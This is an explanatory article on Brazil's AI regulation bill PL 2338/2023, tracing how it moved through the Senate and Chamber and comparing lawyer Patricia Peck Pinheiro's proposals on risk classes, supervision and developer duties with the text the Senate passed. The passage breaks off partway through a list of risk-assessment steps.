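# Patricia Peck Pinheiro on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

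## What is PL 2338/2023, and what part has Patricia Peck Pinheiro played in the debate?

PL 2338/2023 (PL is short for *projeto de lei*, Portuguese for "bill") is a Brazilian bill that would set national rules for developing and using artificial intelligence. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in 2023, and the Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. It is not yet law because the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, still has to vote on it.

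Patricia Peck Pinheiro is a São Paulo lawyer who specialises in digital law. She has advised the Senate on AI regulation since 2022, first in writing and later as a witness at a hearing. She did not sit on the commission that drafted the bill, and she has no vote in Congress.

A bill like this one must pass both houses, starting with the one where it was introduced. The second house then reviews it. If the second house changes the text, the bill goes back to the first house before the president can sign or veto it. Much of the delay since 2024 has to do with that return to the first house.

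### From three bills to one

By 2022 the Senate already had three AI bills before it. PL 5051/2019 set out principles for the use of AI. PL 21/2020 added guidelines for developing and applying it. PL 872/2021 set minimum conditions for AI products and covered in more detail what public authorities should do to promote digital education, research and investment.

That year the president of the Senate appointed a group of legal experts, the jurists' commission, to combine the three bills into a single substitute text. A substitute text (*substitutivo*) is a full rewrite that legislators vote on instead of amending the original bill clause by clause. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, one of Brazil's highest courts, chaired the commission. The jurist Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, responsible for the report and the draft. The commission publicly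 invited written contributions and later extended the deadline to 10 June 2022.

Its draft became the bill that Pacheco introduced the following year. The Senate then set up a temporary AI committee of senators (CTIA, from its Portuguese initials) to examine the bills related to the jurists' report, along with any new ones on the subject. Carlos Viana chaired it and Eduardo Gomes was rapporteur.

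The committee held hearings in 2023 and 2024. The last, on 4 September 2024, was about self-regulation and good practice. The speakers included a vice-president of a Washington technology trade council, a lawyer from Brazil's national confederation of industry, and Ronaldo Lemos, director of a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro. Gomes read out revised versions of his report on 4 July and 28 November 2024 and filed another on 3 December. The committee was due to take up the text on 9 July but postponed it on the same day that Senator Marcos Rogério formally asked for a delay.

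Senators had proposed 198 amendments by the time the committee voted on 5 December 2024. According to the minutes of that meeting, Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), Gomes accepted 27 of them in full and more than 50 in part. In one of several large last changes, he took the AI systems of internet applications off the high-risk list, saying the wording was too generic and could harm freedom of expression. He also added an express ban on systems meant to produce or spread child sexual abuse material, and reworked the copyright provisions in a way he said would balance the interests of the sectors affected. The meeting took 78 minutes. Viana told his colleagues that the report might not be everyone's idea of the best one, but it was the one they had been able to agree on.

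The full Senate voted five days later, after another 45 amendments had come in. Their author withdrew 14, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. The Senate adopted his substitute text with one change of wording, in Article 44. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official log of the bill's progress, lists four senators who voted against: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The entry doesn't give the number of votes in favour, so the four names are weak evidence of how wide the support was. Passing the substitute text also sent seven other AI bills to the archive, including the three from 2019 to 2021. The Senate sent PL 2338/2023 to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

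### What the bill contains

The bill sorts AI systems by risk and puts heavier obligations on the riskier ones. In the 2023 text, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), the top class is "excessive risk", which covers uses that the law would forbid or tightly restrict. The next class, "high risk", lists fourteen uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. People affected by an AI system get the right to know that they are dealing with one, to have its decisions explained, to contest decisions that affect their interests, to have a human take part, and to be free from discrimination. The duties of the companies and public bodies behind the systems include internal governance and, for high-risk systems, an impact assessment, which is a documented study of the harm a system may do and the measures against it. The 2023 text gave enforcement to a federal authority,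 but the Senate's final text creates the SIA, a national system in which several authorities share supervision. The bill also sets penalties. Under the 2023 text, for example, a supplier could be penalized for a false or incomplete assessment of its own system's risk.

Under the bill as Pacheco introduced it, a person who asks why a system reached its decision would be entitled to a free answer in plain language within fifteen days, though the company could extend that deadline once if the case was complex. If an operator could prove that human review was impossible, it would have to find another effective way to reconsider the decision, taking the person's arguments into account, and remedy any damage. The CTIA later amended the article on the rights of people affected by high-risk systems.

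The bill also relies on the LGPD (Law 13.709 of 2018), Brazil's general data protection law, which the ANPD enforces. Pacheco's text refers to the LGPD for the right to correct data that an AI system uses, or to have excessive data deleted. Many AI systems use personal data, so a company could easily have to comply with both laws for the same product.

### Where the bill stands

The bill has moved slowly in the Chamber. In early June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, hoped the special committee on the bill would vote by 9 June and the full Chamber by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week. The rapporteur in the Chamber, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, and Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first, according to O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação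 da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026) and Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). His condition makes sense because the Senate can undo the deputies' changes when the bill comes back.

By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described this as leaving companies in an awkward regulatory vacuum, since the electoral court's strict rules for the 2026 campaign applied to them immediately.

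The elections have passed and the bill is still pending. On 1 October 2026, the Chamber was discussing it together with 37 other proposals, according to Senado Notícias's *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). In *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, Caldero (2026) reported that it was still in the Chamber on 5 November and highlighted a provision that would make AI developers pay copyright holders. No Chamber vote on the bill had been reported by early December. On 3 December, the Chamber passed a different technology bill, which sets competition rules for digital markets, according to Brasil de Fato's *Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais* (2026).

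So the text of December 2024 is the latest that either house has approved, and it may well change again.

### Peck Pinheiro's part

Peck Pinheiro is the founding partner and chief executive of Peck Advogados, a São Paulo law firm that advises companies. In 2010 she founded the iStart institute, which teaches digital ethics and online safety to Brazilian families, teachers and pupils. She wrote a doctoral thesis on AI and intellectual property in 2018 and is a member of the national cybersecurity committee.

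Her firm's clients may be subject to the law she has been advising on, because the bill covers many businesses besides AI laboratories. Pacheco's text applies to "suppliers", who develop a system to market it or use it in their own service, and to "operators", who use one for their own benefit, unless that use is personal and non-professional. A shop that screens job applicants with bought-in software would count as an operator. Any law firm with business clients therefore has an interest in how heavy the duties are, and it is fair to read her proposals with that in mind, though this interest doesn't determine whether they are good.

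Her known interventions in the Senate's work are these:

- **13 May 2022:** a written submission to the jurists' commission, within the original deadline.
- **10 June 2022:** a revised submission of 48 pages, which replaced the first. Four others signed it with her: José Gomes Colhado Neto, Camila Bruna do Nascimento, Milena Mendes Grado and Julia Lonardoni Ramos.
- **26 October 2023:** testimony at a hearing of the CTIA, after Pacheco had introduced his bill.

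Both submissions predate PL 2338/2023. They respond to the three older bills and to the commission's questions, so they cannot be read as praise or criticism of any clause in the later bill. The June version is a joint work that lists her as co-author and organiser. It is therefore reasonable to treat its positions as hers, but readers cannot tell who wrote which passage.

That document, Peck Pinheiro (2022), in *Constribuição*, follows the commission's own list of themes, from the definition of AI to civil liability and audits. It opens by comparing three foreign models. She and her co-signatories read the European Union's draft regulation as putting general rules for all sectors in one central law, leaning towards prohibition and drawing its risk classes rather conservatively. The United States favoured a decentralised approach, with codes of conduct and more room for individual states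 and industries. China had no general AI law and wrote rules for key sectors and particular uses, such as online recommendation algorithms. They argued that Brazil should learn from all three but adopt its own hybrid model, with common ethical principles for everyone and separate rules for each sector under its own regulator.

They wrote that "severe criticisms" of the older bills were necessary, but they asked the commission to keep one part of PL 872/2021, the provisions on digital education and on AI research and development. This request reflects her own work, as the submission then describes iStart as an example of private and civic groups taking up digital safety before the government made it a priority.

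They also argued that a legal definition of AI has to be able to change, because AI is a family of technologies, some of which do not exist yet. Pacheco's text of the following year defines an AI system as a computer system, with some degree of autonomy, that infers how to reach given objectives and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions. It specifies that the system does this using machine learning, or logic and knowledge representation. This definition is broad enough to cover a good deal of future technology, but a new method that fitted neither description could fall outside it, so the bill only partly met the submission's request. Even a closer match would not prove that the jurists had taken anything from her, since they had invited contributions from the public and had the same foreign models to draw on.

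Her October 2023 testimony is different because by then there was a bill to discuss. But she testified almost fourteen months before the Senate vote, and Gomes rewrote the text several times in between. Her views on risk, supervision and duties can be compared with what the Senate passed, but the record does not include her response to any differences.

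## How did she want AI systems sorted by risk, and what did the Senate choose?

Peck Pinheiro proposed five classes of risk in 2022, and the Senate settled on three in 2024. She disagreed with the European Union's draft on only one boundary between classes, because she wanted a lower class for systems such as credit scoring. Pacheco's bill of 2023 had no such class. In June 2024, Gomes took credit scoring off the high-risk list, treating it more lightly than Peck Pinheiro had asked.

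### Her five classes

In their June 2022 submission, Peck Pinheiro and her co-signatories proposed the five risk classes below. The common principles and the law's minimum requirements would apply to all of them.

| Class | Test | Examples | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Endangers life or physical integrity, or can perpetuate discrimination | Biased systems in criminal justice or prisons; systems designed to distort behaviour in harmful ways | Ban, apart from supervised testing |
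| Elevated | Steers decisions that can affect human life | Biometric identification; safety components of traffic, water, gas and power networks; admission to schools; recruitment | Sector rules, and a continuing risk assessment with an impact report |
| Relevant | Affects fundamental and social rights, usually through freedom of choice or access to goods and services | Credit scoring; other automated decisions that fit neither class above | Sector rules, and the same assessment and report |
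| Mitigated | Carries some risk, but less than the classes above | Systems that handle only personal data, for interacting with people; systems that generate or alter images, audio or video | No AI rules for the sector, though bodies such as the ANPD can still step in |
| Low | Brings benefits instead of risks | Anything outside the other four classes | The general law only |

A system ranks higher on this scale if it makes choices about human life, physically endangers someone, reaches many people over a long time, or is liable to discriminate. The signatories traced discrimination to past prejudice in old data, a lack of diversity in development teams, and prejudice that systems pick up from their users.

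The boundaries between the classes are unclear. Recruitment and school admissions come under elevated risk, but neither is a matter of life or death, and both look more like questions of access, which is the test for relevant risk. The signatories took these examples from the European draft and said that Brazil should check them against its own conditions, so they may not have meant to endorse them. They put image and audio manipulation in the mitigated class, but later grouped forged content with higher risks that call for specific duties. Their definition of unacceptable risk bans only "commercial use". Courts and prisons don't usually use software commercially, so taken literally, the ban would not cover the systems they gave as an example, although elsewhere they ruled out developing such systems or making them available at all.

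The practical difference between elevated and relevant risk is also unclear. Sector regulators would write rules for both, and both would need the same assessment and report. A regulator could be stricter with one than the other, but the submission doesn't require that.

Peck Pinheiro's risk scheme was still changing when she first submitted it. In the May version of *Contribuições para Regulação de Inteligência Artificial*, Peck Pinheiro (2022) proposed four classes: unacceptable, relevant, mitigated and low. A table a few pages later adds a fifth, "high or elevated". She also called police facial recognition an example of high risk in May, but the corresponding sentence in the June version mentions only a debate about its use and the risk of discrimination.

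### Recommending, choosing and changing behaviour

To place a system in a class, she also wanted to look at how it takes part in a decision. For this she borrowed three categories from Karen Yeung, a professor at Birmingham Law School. A system that *recommends* ranks some options and leaves the choice to the user, as a film or music service does. A system that *chooses* picks the result itself, and has more autonomy still if it doesn't ask the user to confirm. A system that *changes behaviour* produces results that people adapt to, and her examples here involve copyright and biometric data, including facial recognition. (The English labels in the submission are less helpful. Recommending appears there as "standard setting", and choosing as "information gathering and monitoring".)

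These categories matter because the same software can do more or less damage depending on whether a person or the software makes the final decision. A bank might give a credit score to a loan officer as advice, or let the score reject applicants automatically. The signatories said this distinction would be very important for setting the risk criteria, but they left it out of their definitions of the five classes. Credit scoring is a relevant risk in both cases.

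The Senate made more use of the idea. *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024), one of the two substitute texts from June 2024, exempts "intermediate technologies" from the high-risk class if they don't influence or determine a result or decision. Under this rule, software that only sorts the paperwork for a decision could avoid the heavier duties, even in a court or a hospital.

### A prison term and a credit score

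The European draft of 2021 counted effects on fundamental rights as a reason to class a system as high-risk. Peck Pinheiro thought this went somewhat too far and would have moved such systems down to "relevant risk". She wrote that it makes no sense to assign the same level of risk to deciding how long someone stays in prison and deciding how much money to lend someone, because only the first restricts a person's liberty.

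The comparison is partly persuasive, because a prisoner can't get back months served by mistake, while a rejected borrower can try another lender. But by her own criteria credit scoring is also serious, since it affects many people and can easily repeat old patterns of discrimination. The example therefore supports having more than one level, but doesn't settle how strict the lower one should be.

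She classified credit scoring as a relevant risk but did not classify the prison decision. That decision would be at least an elevated risk because it restricts liberty, and an unacceptable risk if the system perpetuated bias.

Pacheco's bill put both decisions in the same class. In the text that Senado Federal published in 2023, the high-risk list in Article 17 includes credit rating, the administration of justice, and assessments of whether someone is likely to offend or reoffend. The class has no grades within it, which is what she had objected to in the European draft a year earlier. Article 18 also let the federal authority add a use that met only one of nine criteria, including a possible negative effect on rights or on the use of a service. That criterion is close to her definition of relevant risk, so most of what she wanted in the lower class could have ended up in the higher one.

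In June 2024 Gomes separated the two by removing credit rating from the high-risk list, which had become Article 14. The list still included systems that help judges investigate facts and apply the law, where they put individual liberties and the democratic rule of law at risk. Article 13 banned systems that assess people's personality or past behaviour to estimate the risk that they will commit a crime or reoffend. For a prison decision, a program that estimated the risk of reoffending would therefore be illegal, while one that helped a judge apply the sentencing rules would be high-risk. The boundary between banned and high-risk systems was still unclear, because Article 14 also listed profiling by administrative authorities to predict whether an offence would happen again.

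Another item in Article 14, on access to essential private services, might still have covered some loans, but that reading is weak. The 2023 list included both that item and credit rating, which suggests that the drafters considered them different things.

The text passed in December 2024 probably kept this arrangement. In *Complementação de Voto*, a report from the last days before the committee's vote, Gomes listed his main changes, and none of them put credit scoring back or lifted the ban on predicting crime. The evidence for the prison decision is more direct. *Privacidade em Pauta*, a study of the passed text by FIEMG, the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, gives judicial decisions as an example of high risk. The study needs some care because its chapter on definitions still uses the terms of the 2023 bill, but its chapter on risk uses the newer ones.

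This matters to someone who is refused a loan. Gomes's June text gave people affected by high-risk systems, or by any system with significant legal effects, the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review. According to FIEMG, the text the Senate passed gives these rights only to people affected by high-risk systems. If credit scoring did stay off the high-risk list, a rejected borrower would have to rely on the LGPD, which already lets people ask for a review of fully automated decisions, including those about their credit profile. It would also mean that the Senate agreed with Peck Pinheiro that the two decisions are different, but required less of lenders than she did. Under her scheme, lenders would also have had to keep assessing their scoring systems and reporting on the impact.

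### The Senate's three classes

FIEMG describes the classes in the text the Senate passed as excessive, high, and low or minimal risk. The lowest class covers most of the systems she had divided among relevant, mitigated and low risk. It can include credit scoring, image generators and crop-monitoring software, though other provisions may apply to some of them.

The top risk class, banned systems, grew as the bill went through the Senate. Pacheco's text banned subliminal techniques that lead people into harmful behaviour, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and abusive social scoring by the state. The first two are close to her proposal to ban systems that distort behaviour. In June 2024, Gomes added crime prediction and autonomous weapons to the bans. His list also banned real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and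 recapturing fugitives. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Classificacao de Riscos* (2025), a note by a coalition of digital rights groups, interprets the list of bans as allowing additions but not removals.

The ban on predicting crime brought the bill closer to her 2022 scheme, in which biased criminal-justice systems were an unacceptable risk. The Senate's version is broader in one way, because it also covers tools that no one has shown to be biased.

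The high-risk list is open as well. Gomes argued that a fixed list would leave the law static and give businesses whose uses weren't on it an unfair advantage over those whose uses were. To limit regulators' discretion, he strengthened their duty to give reasons when they add a use. He had already changed the preliminary assessment, in which a company works out the risk class of its own system, from an obligation into good practice. The 2023 bill required this assessment for every system before it reached the market. If companies can skip it, a dangerous use that isn't on the list is more likely to go unnoticed until a regulator finds it.

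Senators bargained late over one of the criteria for adding new uses. Those on the right wanted to remove the risk to "information integrity", which also covers freedom of expression and the democratic process. Gomes at first refused, pointing out that the United Nations and the G20 already used the concept, but he later agreed to remove the criterion at the opposition's request, according to Brasil de Fato. One person quoted there thought removing it might have little effect, because information integrity was still among the law's general foundations.

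### Should Brazil have started with particular sectors?

In her October 2023 testimony, Peck Pinheiro said that Brazil needed an AI law, but suggested giving priority to areas where AI was already in use, such as smart cars, health, and video surveillance with facial recognition. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), she said more than 21 countries had begun by regulating some part of the field, because a law covering everything is very hard to write. She argued that this approach would let lawmakers judge the risks more accurately than they could with generic wording, which tends to be hard to apply or to get in the way of innovation. She didn't return to her five classes.

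She didn't name the countries or point to a clause that got a risk wrong, but later changes to the bill give her some support. Gomes dropped internet applications from the high-risk list because he considered the wording generic, and he had already narrowed other items by June 2024. For example, Pacheco's list covered AI applications throughout health care, while the June text covered only help with diagnosis and medical procedures, and only where there was a significant risk to someone's physical or mental integrity.

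Marcela Mattiuzzo, who spoke just before Peck Pinheiro, made the case for a general law. Mattiuzzo, of Ibrac, an institute that studies competition, consumer affairs and international trade, told the committee that sorting by risk makes particular sense in a law that covers many sectors and very different systems. The duties can then vary with what each system does. A sector-by-sector approach also has trouble with uses that belong to no single sector. Banks, hospitals and shops all recruit staff, and one general-purpose model can serve all three. If Brazil had begun with rules for cars and health, hiring software could have gone without AI rules for years.

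Mattiuzzo compared the bill's risk-based logic to the European Union's, but said that probably no other country had created specific rights for people affected by AI. She objected that these rights were the same at every level of risk. The Senate later addressed much of this objection by reserving the rights to explanation, contestation and review for high-risk systems, which also made it more important which systems were on the high-risk list.

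Peck Pinheiro said she agreed with Mattiuzzo, and their positions are largely compatible. She still wanted one law with standard concepts and principles, as she had in 2022, and some duties for every AI system. Her point about accuracy is a good reason to let people who know a sector fill in the details, but a weaker reason to delay general rules until each sector has its own. The June 2024 text combined the two approaches by keeping a national list of high-risk uses and letting sectoral regulators decide which uses in their own markets belonged on it.

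## Who did she think should supervise AI?

Peck Pinheiro wanted Brazil's existing regulators to supervise AI, each in its own sector, and in 2022 she saw no need for a new authority. The Senate also left most of the supervision to those regulators, but it chose the ANPD to coordinate them, a job she had wanted a commission to do. It also made the ANPD responsible for activities that have no regulator, which her plan did not cover.

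### The 2022 plan

Under the hybrid model in Peck Pinheiro's June submission, one general law would cover every AI system, and sectoral regulators would make and enforce further rules only for the three highest of her five risk classes. Both the law and the central bank's rules would apply to a bank's credit-scoring model, while only the law would apply to most farming software.

She and her co-signatories rejected rigid definitions, but they also opposed a law that only stated broad principles and left the rest to regulators. They thought such a law would create uncertainty because each agency would decide in its own way and time. They wanted Congress to set the criteria for the risk classes and the agencies to fill in the details.

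The plan relied on three kinds of public body:

| Body | Members | Work |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics committees | A working group inside each existing regulator, with no separate legal personality | Make and enforce AI rules for the sector |
| National AI commission | Delegates from the committees, the Chamber, the Senate and the "Procuradoria Nacional" | Discuss the effects of AI; coordinate and guide the regulators |
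| Observatory of ethical AI behaviour | Civil society, companies, and Brazilian and foreign organisations, as guests | Discuss rules, principles and risks; possibly run tests and technical audits |

The observatory could include a test centre like Inmetro, the federal institute for measurement and product standards. Trade associations could write codes of conduct for their members, and companies could set up their own ethics committees.

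The submission doesn't specify which office the "Procuradoria Nacional" is. It also says that regulators *may* supervise AI but *must* create ethics committees. If supervision is optional, a reluctant regulator could leave its whole sector without AI rules.

A bigger problem is that the plan doesn't make clear who would write the rules for risky uses that belong to no single sector, such as recruitment software.

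### "Distributed self-regulation"

In the May version, Peck Pinheiro called the model "distributed self-regulation", after the distributed networks that the engineer Paul Baran described in 1964. She explained these as networks whose points all connect with one another, an idea that helped lead to the internet. In her model, different bodies would each be responsible for particular questions about the riskier systems. The June version calls the model "hybrid" and replaces the passage on Baran with a list of premises.

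The old name was misleading in two ways. "Self-regulation" usually means that companies write their own rules, but here public regulators would write most of the rules. The network also wasn't fully distributed, because one law and one national commission would unite it.

Both versions also recommend responsive regulation, a theory Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book. They wanted to get past the argument over more or less regulation by combining public and private rules. Under this theory, the state intervenes more forcefully when companies comply less. A regulator might begin with a warning, then impose fines, and only later stop the activity.

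The submission drew on a 2021 article by José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira, who found elements of this approach in the LGPD. The law has graduated penalties, requires companies to appoint someone to deal with the authority, and lets the authority recognise good-practice rules that companies publish. Peck Pinheiro also took up a later addition to the theory, the "regulatory diamond", in which civil groups give the regulator information and advice. She gave the central bank's consultations as an example.

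This fits reasonably well with her risk classes. A system's class would determine which rules apply to it, and the company's record would determine how strictly the regulator enforces them. But companies have little reason to heed warnings from an agency that lacks the staff to follow up, so the approach would work better in sectors with well-staffed regulators.

### Naming the regulators in the law

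Peck Pinheiro argued on constitutional grounds that the AI law would have to name each regulator it authorised and limit that regulator's powers. In Brazil, she wrote, a regulation always depends on an earlier law. Congress can let a regulator work out the details, but the regulator can't create obligations that have no basis in the law. She also wanted a chapter of common definitions, so that companies could build to one standard.

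This would make it easier for a company to challenge a regulator that went too far. It would also make the system slower to change, because Congress would have to amend the law to add another regulator.

### Testing banned systems

Her plan would ban systems of unacceptable risk but let developers test them in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where they could try to prove they had reduced or removed the danger. The regulators would write the sandbox rules, either separately or through the national commission. She quoted Brazil's 2021 AI strategy for the procedure, in which a regulator invites applications and supervises the tests. If developers meet minimum safety conditions, the regulator doesn't punish them for risks that come to light. At the end, it decides whether the product can go on the market.

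That last step is hard to reconcile with a ban. If a regulator can approve a system that Congress has prohibited, the ban is really a licensing rule. The step also conflicts with her constitutional argument, unless the law expressly lets the regulator lift the ban. The May version handled this better. Developers would show their prototypes to the national commission and try to persuade Congress to update the list of banned systems. This would take longer, but the decision would stay with legislators.

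Whether testing makes sense depends on why the system is banned. An AI system used in prisons that discriminates because of its training data might be fixable, and its developer would need to test it to find out. But a system designed to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways has harm as its purpose, and a realistic test would involve using it on people.

### The Senate's system

The SIA doesn't need a new authority either. The text that went to the full Senate on 10 December 2024 made the ANPD its coordinator, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deve votar regulamentação da IA nesta terça*. Brasil de Fato reported that existing agencies keep the main regulatory role and have seats in the system. Where an activity has no regulator, a "residual" regulator has full power to make rules, inspect and punish.

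Palma (2025), in *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, a legal opinion for the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, describes the coordinating authority, which would be the ANPD, as the residual regulator too. In her reading, its main task is to issue general rules that give the whole system a minimum of uniformity.

Shortly before the committee vote, Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus tried to delete the residual power. They argued that the text granted it twice and that it gave one authority too much power. Gomes accepted their amendments only in part, to make clear that the power covered gaps left by other authorities. Peck Pinheiro's plan leaves such a gap for recruitment software, and the Senate's solution is better than hers.

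Gomes also refused to give business confederations three seats in the SIA, because he saw the SIA as a way to coordinate public bodies, not to represent sectors. Her plan would also have kept companies off the commission that guided the regulators and placed them in the observatory instead.

The two schemes' similarity is weak evidence of influence. Agencies such as the central bank already supervised their own markets, so almost any Brazilian scheme would have given them a large role.

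Her view of the ANPD's new role is also unclear. In 2022 she mentioned it, along with the consumer agency Procon and the competition authority Cade, as one of several bodies that could step in on systems of mitigated risk. She has made no known comment since then on its place in the SIA. Her objection to a new authority doesn't settle the question, because she objected to one that dealt only with AI, and the ANPD already existed for another purpose.

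### One authority or many?

In *PL 2338* (2024), the ANPD argued that it should have a leading role because data protection, by its nature, matters in both the public and the private sphere. It also called for a coordinated and technically informed approach. Machado, Anjos and colleagues (2023) had analysed Pacheco's bill on the ANPD's behalf in *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)*, and the ANPD built on their work when it commented on the substitute text in May 2024.

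This is a fair point, because AI is used across sectors much as personal data is. But the ANPD was asking for more power for itself, and some serious AI risks, such as a fault in software that controls a gas network, have little to do with personal data.

The burden on companies is a stronger argument for a central authority. A firm that sells the same fraud-detection software to banks, insurers and phone companies could face three sets of rules and three forms of impact assessment. If one authority sets the common requirements, the firm can do most of the compliance work once.

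Peck Pinheiro admitted that her model could produce uneven rules. Regulators in some sectors are better equipped and prepared than others, so they might regulate more strictly and inspect more often. She worried that this could hold back AI development and put a heavier burden on sectors such as finance. As a remedy, she proposed putting general criteria in the law. She also thought it essential for regulators to work together within the limits of their powers.

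She gave mergers as an example of why they should. The authorities that review a merger aren't experts in data protection, but they know more about the companies than the people whose data is at stake do, and they can bring in privacy specialists. A purely sectoral system could miss the connection between mergers and data protection.

Her remedy is weaker than the Senate's, because the national commission could guide regulators but had no clear power to overrule them. But a central authority that knows little about medical devices could write rules that hospitals can't use. Giving the general rules to one body and the specific rules to sector regulators is sensible, though the two will sometimes disagree about which rules are general.

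### The government's bill

The federal government has since proposed its own version of the SIA in PL 6237/2025, which it introduced in the Chamber on 8 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*. CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, says the government wanted to avoid a "defect of initiative". Under the constitution, only the president can propose laws that create or reorganise federal executive bodies, and PL 2338/2023 came from a senator. A court could therefore strike down the SIA even if both houses had approved it. Peck Pinheiro's plan might have had the same problem, since it would have made federal agencies set up new committees.

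Marques Junior (2025) notes in *Mensagem 1.845, de 8 de dezembro de 2025 da Presidência da República* that the new bill changes parts of the Senate's scheme. The bill puts a council of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD at the top of the system. The council would approve strategic guidelines for the regulators to carry out, giving ministers more influence over supervision than they had in Peck Pinheiro's plan.

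Below the council, the ANPD would issue binding general rules on matters such as impact assessments and the reporting of serious incidents. It would also regulate sectors that have no regulator of their own. Sectoral regulators would write the specific rules for their markets, order audits, add high-risk uses and impose penalties. The bill would also create two committees, one for civil society and business and one for independent experts. Together they resemble her observatory, but they would only advise, and the ANPD would accredit outside institutions to use data for audits and research.

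Two provisions go against what she asked for in 2022. She wanted the law to name the regulators that belong to the SIA, but the bill only lists the powers of sectoral regulators and leaves the government to decide later which ones belong. The bill also lets regulators relax or waive obligations, within the council's guidelines. She would have let regulators add to the law's minimum steps for assessing risk, but not weaken those steps. If one regulator waives a duty that another enforces, the result is the unevenness she warned about.

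Sectoral regulators could also run sandboxes, with priority for small companies, start-ups and research institutions. The regulators would have to notify the ANPD, which could comment. The bill's sandbox provisions don't mention testing banned systems.

The ANPD has meanwhile gained a stronger legal status. A provisional measure turned it into a regulatory agency in 2025, and Congress made the change permanent with Law 15.352 of 25 February 2026, according to a 2026 ANPD document. Lobato (2026), in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*, reported in September that the agency is also setting up an AI centre to train specialists and build the infrastructure it needs to examine AI systems. Lucas Anjos, who heads technological innovation at the agency, said that AI was already one of the main concerns of its enforcement and regulatory staff, whatever happened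 to the bills in Congress.

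## What duties did she want the law to impose, and how did she weigh them against innovation?

Peck Pinheiro wanted a short AI law that would give developers a few duties to build into every system and keep the heavier ones, such as impact assessments, for riskier systems. She expected investors to avoid a country with too many rules or none at all. The Senate's text of December 2024 likewise keeps most of the heavy duties for high-risk systems. It leaves out her proposal that systems be required to know the law, and it bans most live facial recognition in public places, which she had criticised in July.

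### Duties from the factory

At the October 2023 hearing, Peck Pinheiro argued for a law because people were already living with the effects of AI. She wanted it to contain only the essentials, since technology and social habits change faster than Congress can legislate. According to the Senado Federal transcript, she then proposed several "factory obligations" for any AI system.

She wanted developers to make every system identify itself as artificial, with visible signs and, for accessibility, sounds. She connected this duty with deepfakes and with frauds that criminals were already committing with AI. A system would also have to know the laws that apply to it. She argued that people can't escape liability by pleading ignorance of the law, so an algorithm shouldn't be able to either, and that a smart car shouldn't leave the factory without knowing the national traffic code. She also wanted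 systems to have to report to the authorities and cooperate with them.

Requiring AI to identify itself was the least controversial of these ideas. Pacheco's bill already gave people the right to know that they were dealing with AI, and the Senate kept that right at every level of risk. Her version puts more of the responsibility for telling them on the developer. If a shop bought a chatbot and didn't tell its customers, a built-in signal would still warn them.

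The duty to know the law is harder to apply. The traffic code suits her argument because many of its rules, such as speed limits, are definite enough for an engineer to program. But whether a sales message misleads consumers is a matter of judgement, and courts disagree about it. Laws also change, so the manufacturer would have to keep updating the car after selling it. And since nobody can fine software, the duty would have to fall on a company, which must already obey the law.

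The reporting duty she proposed is the vaguest, because she didn't specify who would report what. If she meant that companies should report accidents, Pacheco's bill already required them to report serious security incidents. If she meant that AI systems should report their users, the systems would have to monitor people for signs of wrongdoing and would sometimes report innocent people.

### Would data protection stop a bank from checking for a heartbeat?

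Self-identification only helps when the people running a system want to obey the law. A fraudster who clones a voice will remove the label. Peck Pinheiro told the committee that she had taken part in tests of ways to detect AI passed off as a person, and that this required as much data as possible, perhaps even a heartbeat, which AI was not yet copying. She therefore objected to the bill's data minimization rule, which she thought could harm the people it was supposed to protect.

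This objection is weak as a reading of the law. The LGPD limits companies to the minimum data *necessary for their purpose*, and Pacheco's bill built on that law and called for techniques that reduce the use of personal data. If a bank needs a pulse reading to tell a customer from an impostor, minimisation allows it. The LGPD gives extra protection to health and biometric data, but expressly allows an exception for preventing fraud when a company identifies people in electronic systems. The bank still couldn't use the pulse reading to sell insurance, or ask for one when a call to the customer's usual number would be enough.

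Her stronger argument is that a cautious legal department might read "minimise" as "collect less" and drop a useful check. Congress could prevent that by adding a sentence confirming that detecting impostors is a legitimate purpose, without weakening the rule for everyone else.

It is also unclear how long a heartbeat would work as proof. Forgers would have a strong incentive to learn to imitate one, and companies would then want another bodily signal. Each round would give companies more sensitive data about honest customers.

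### Assessing the risk, and then assessing it again

The 2022 submission deals with more familiar duties. Peck Pinheiro and her co-signatories wanted a continuing risk assessment for systems of relevant or elevated risk, with at least these five steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and foreseeable risks.
2. Estimate the risks if people use the system for something other than its purpose, in ways that one could reasonably foresee.
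3. Take measures against those risks that match the generally recognised state of the art.
4. Analyse the risks that remain, and the measures against them.
5. Record whether each remaining risk has been reduced, accepted, increased or eliminated, and set a date for the next assessment.

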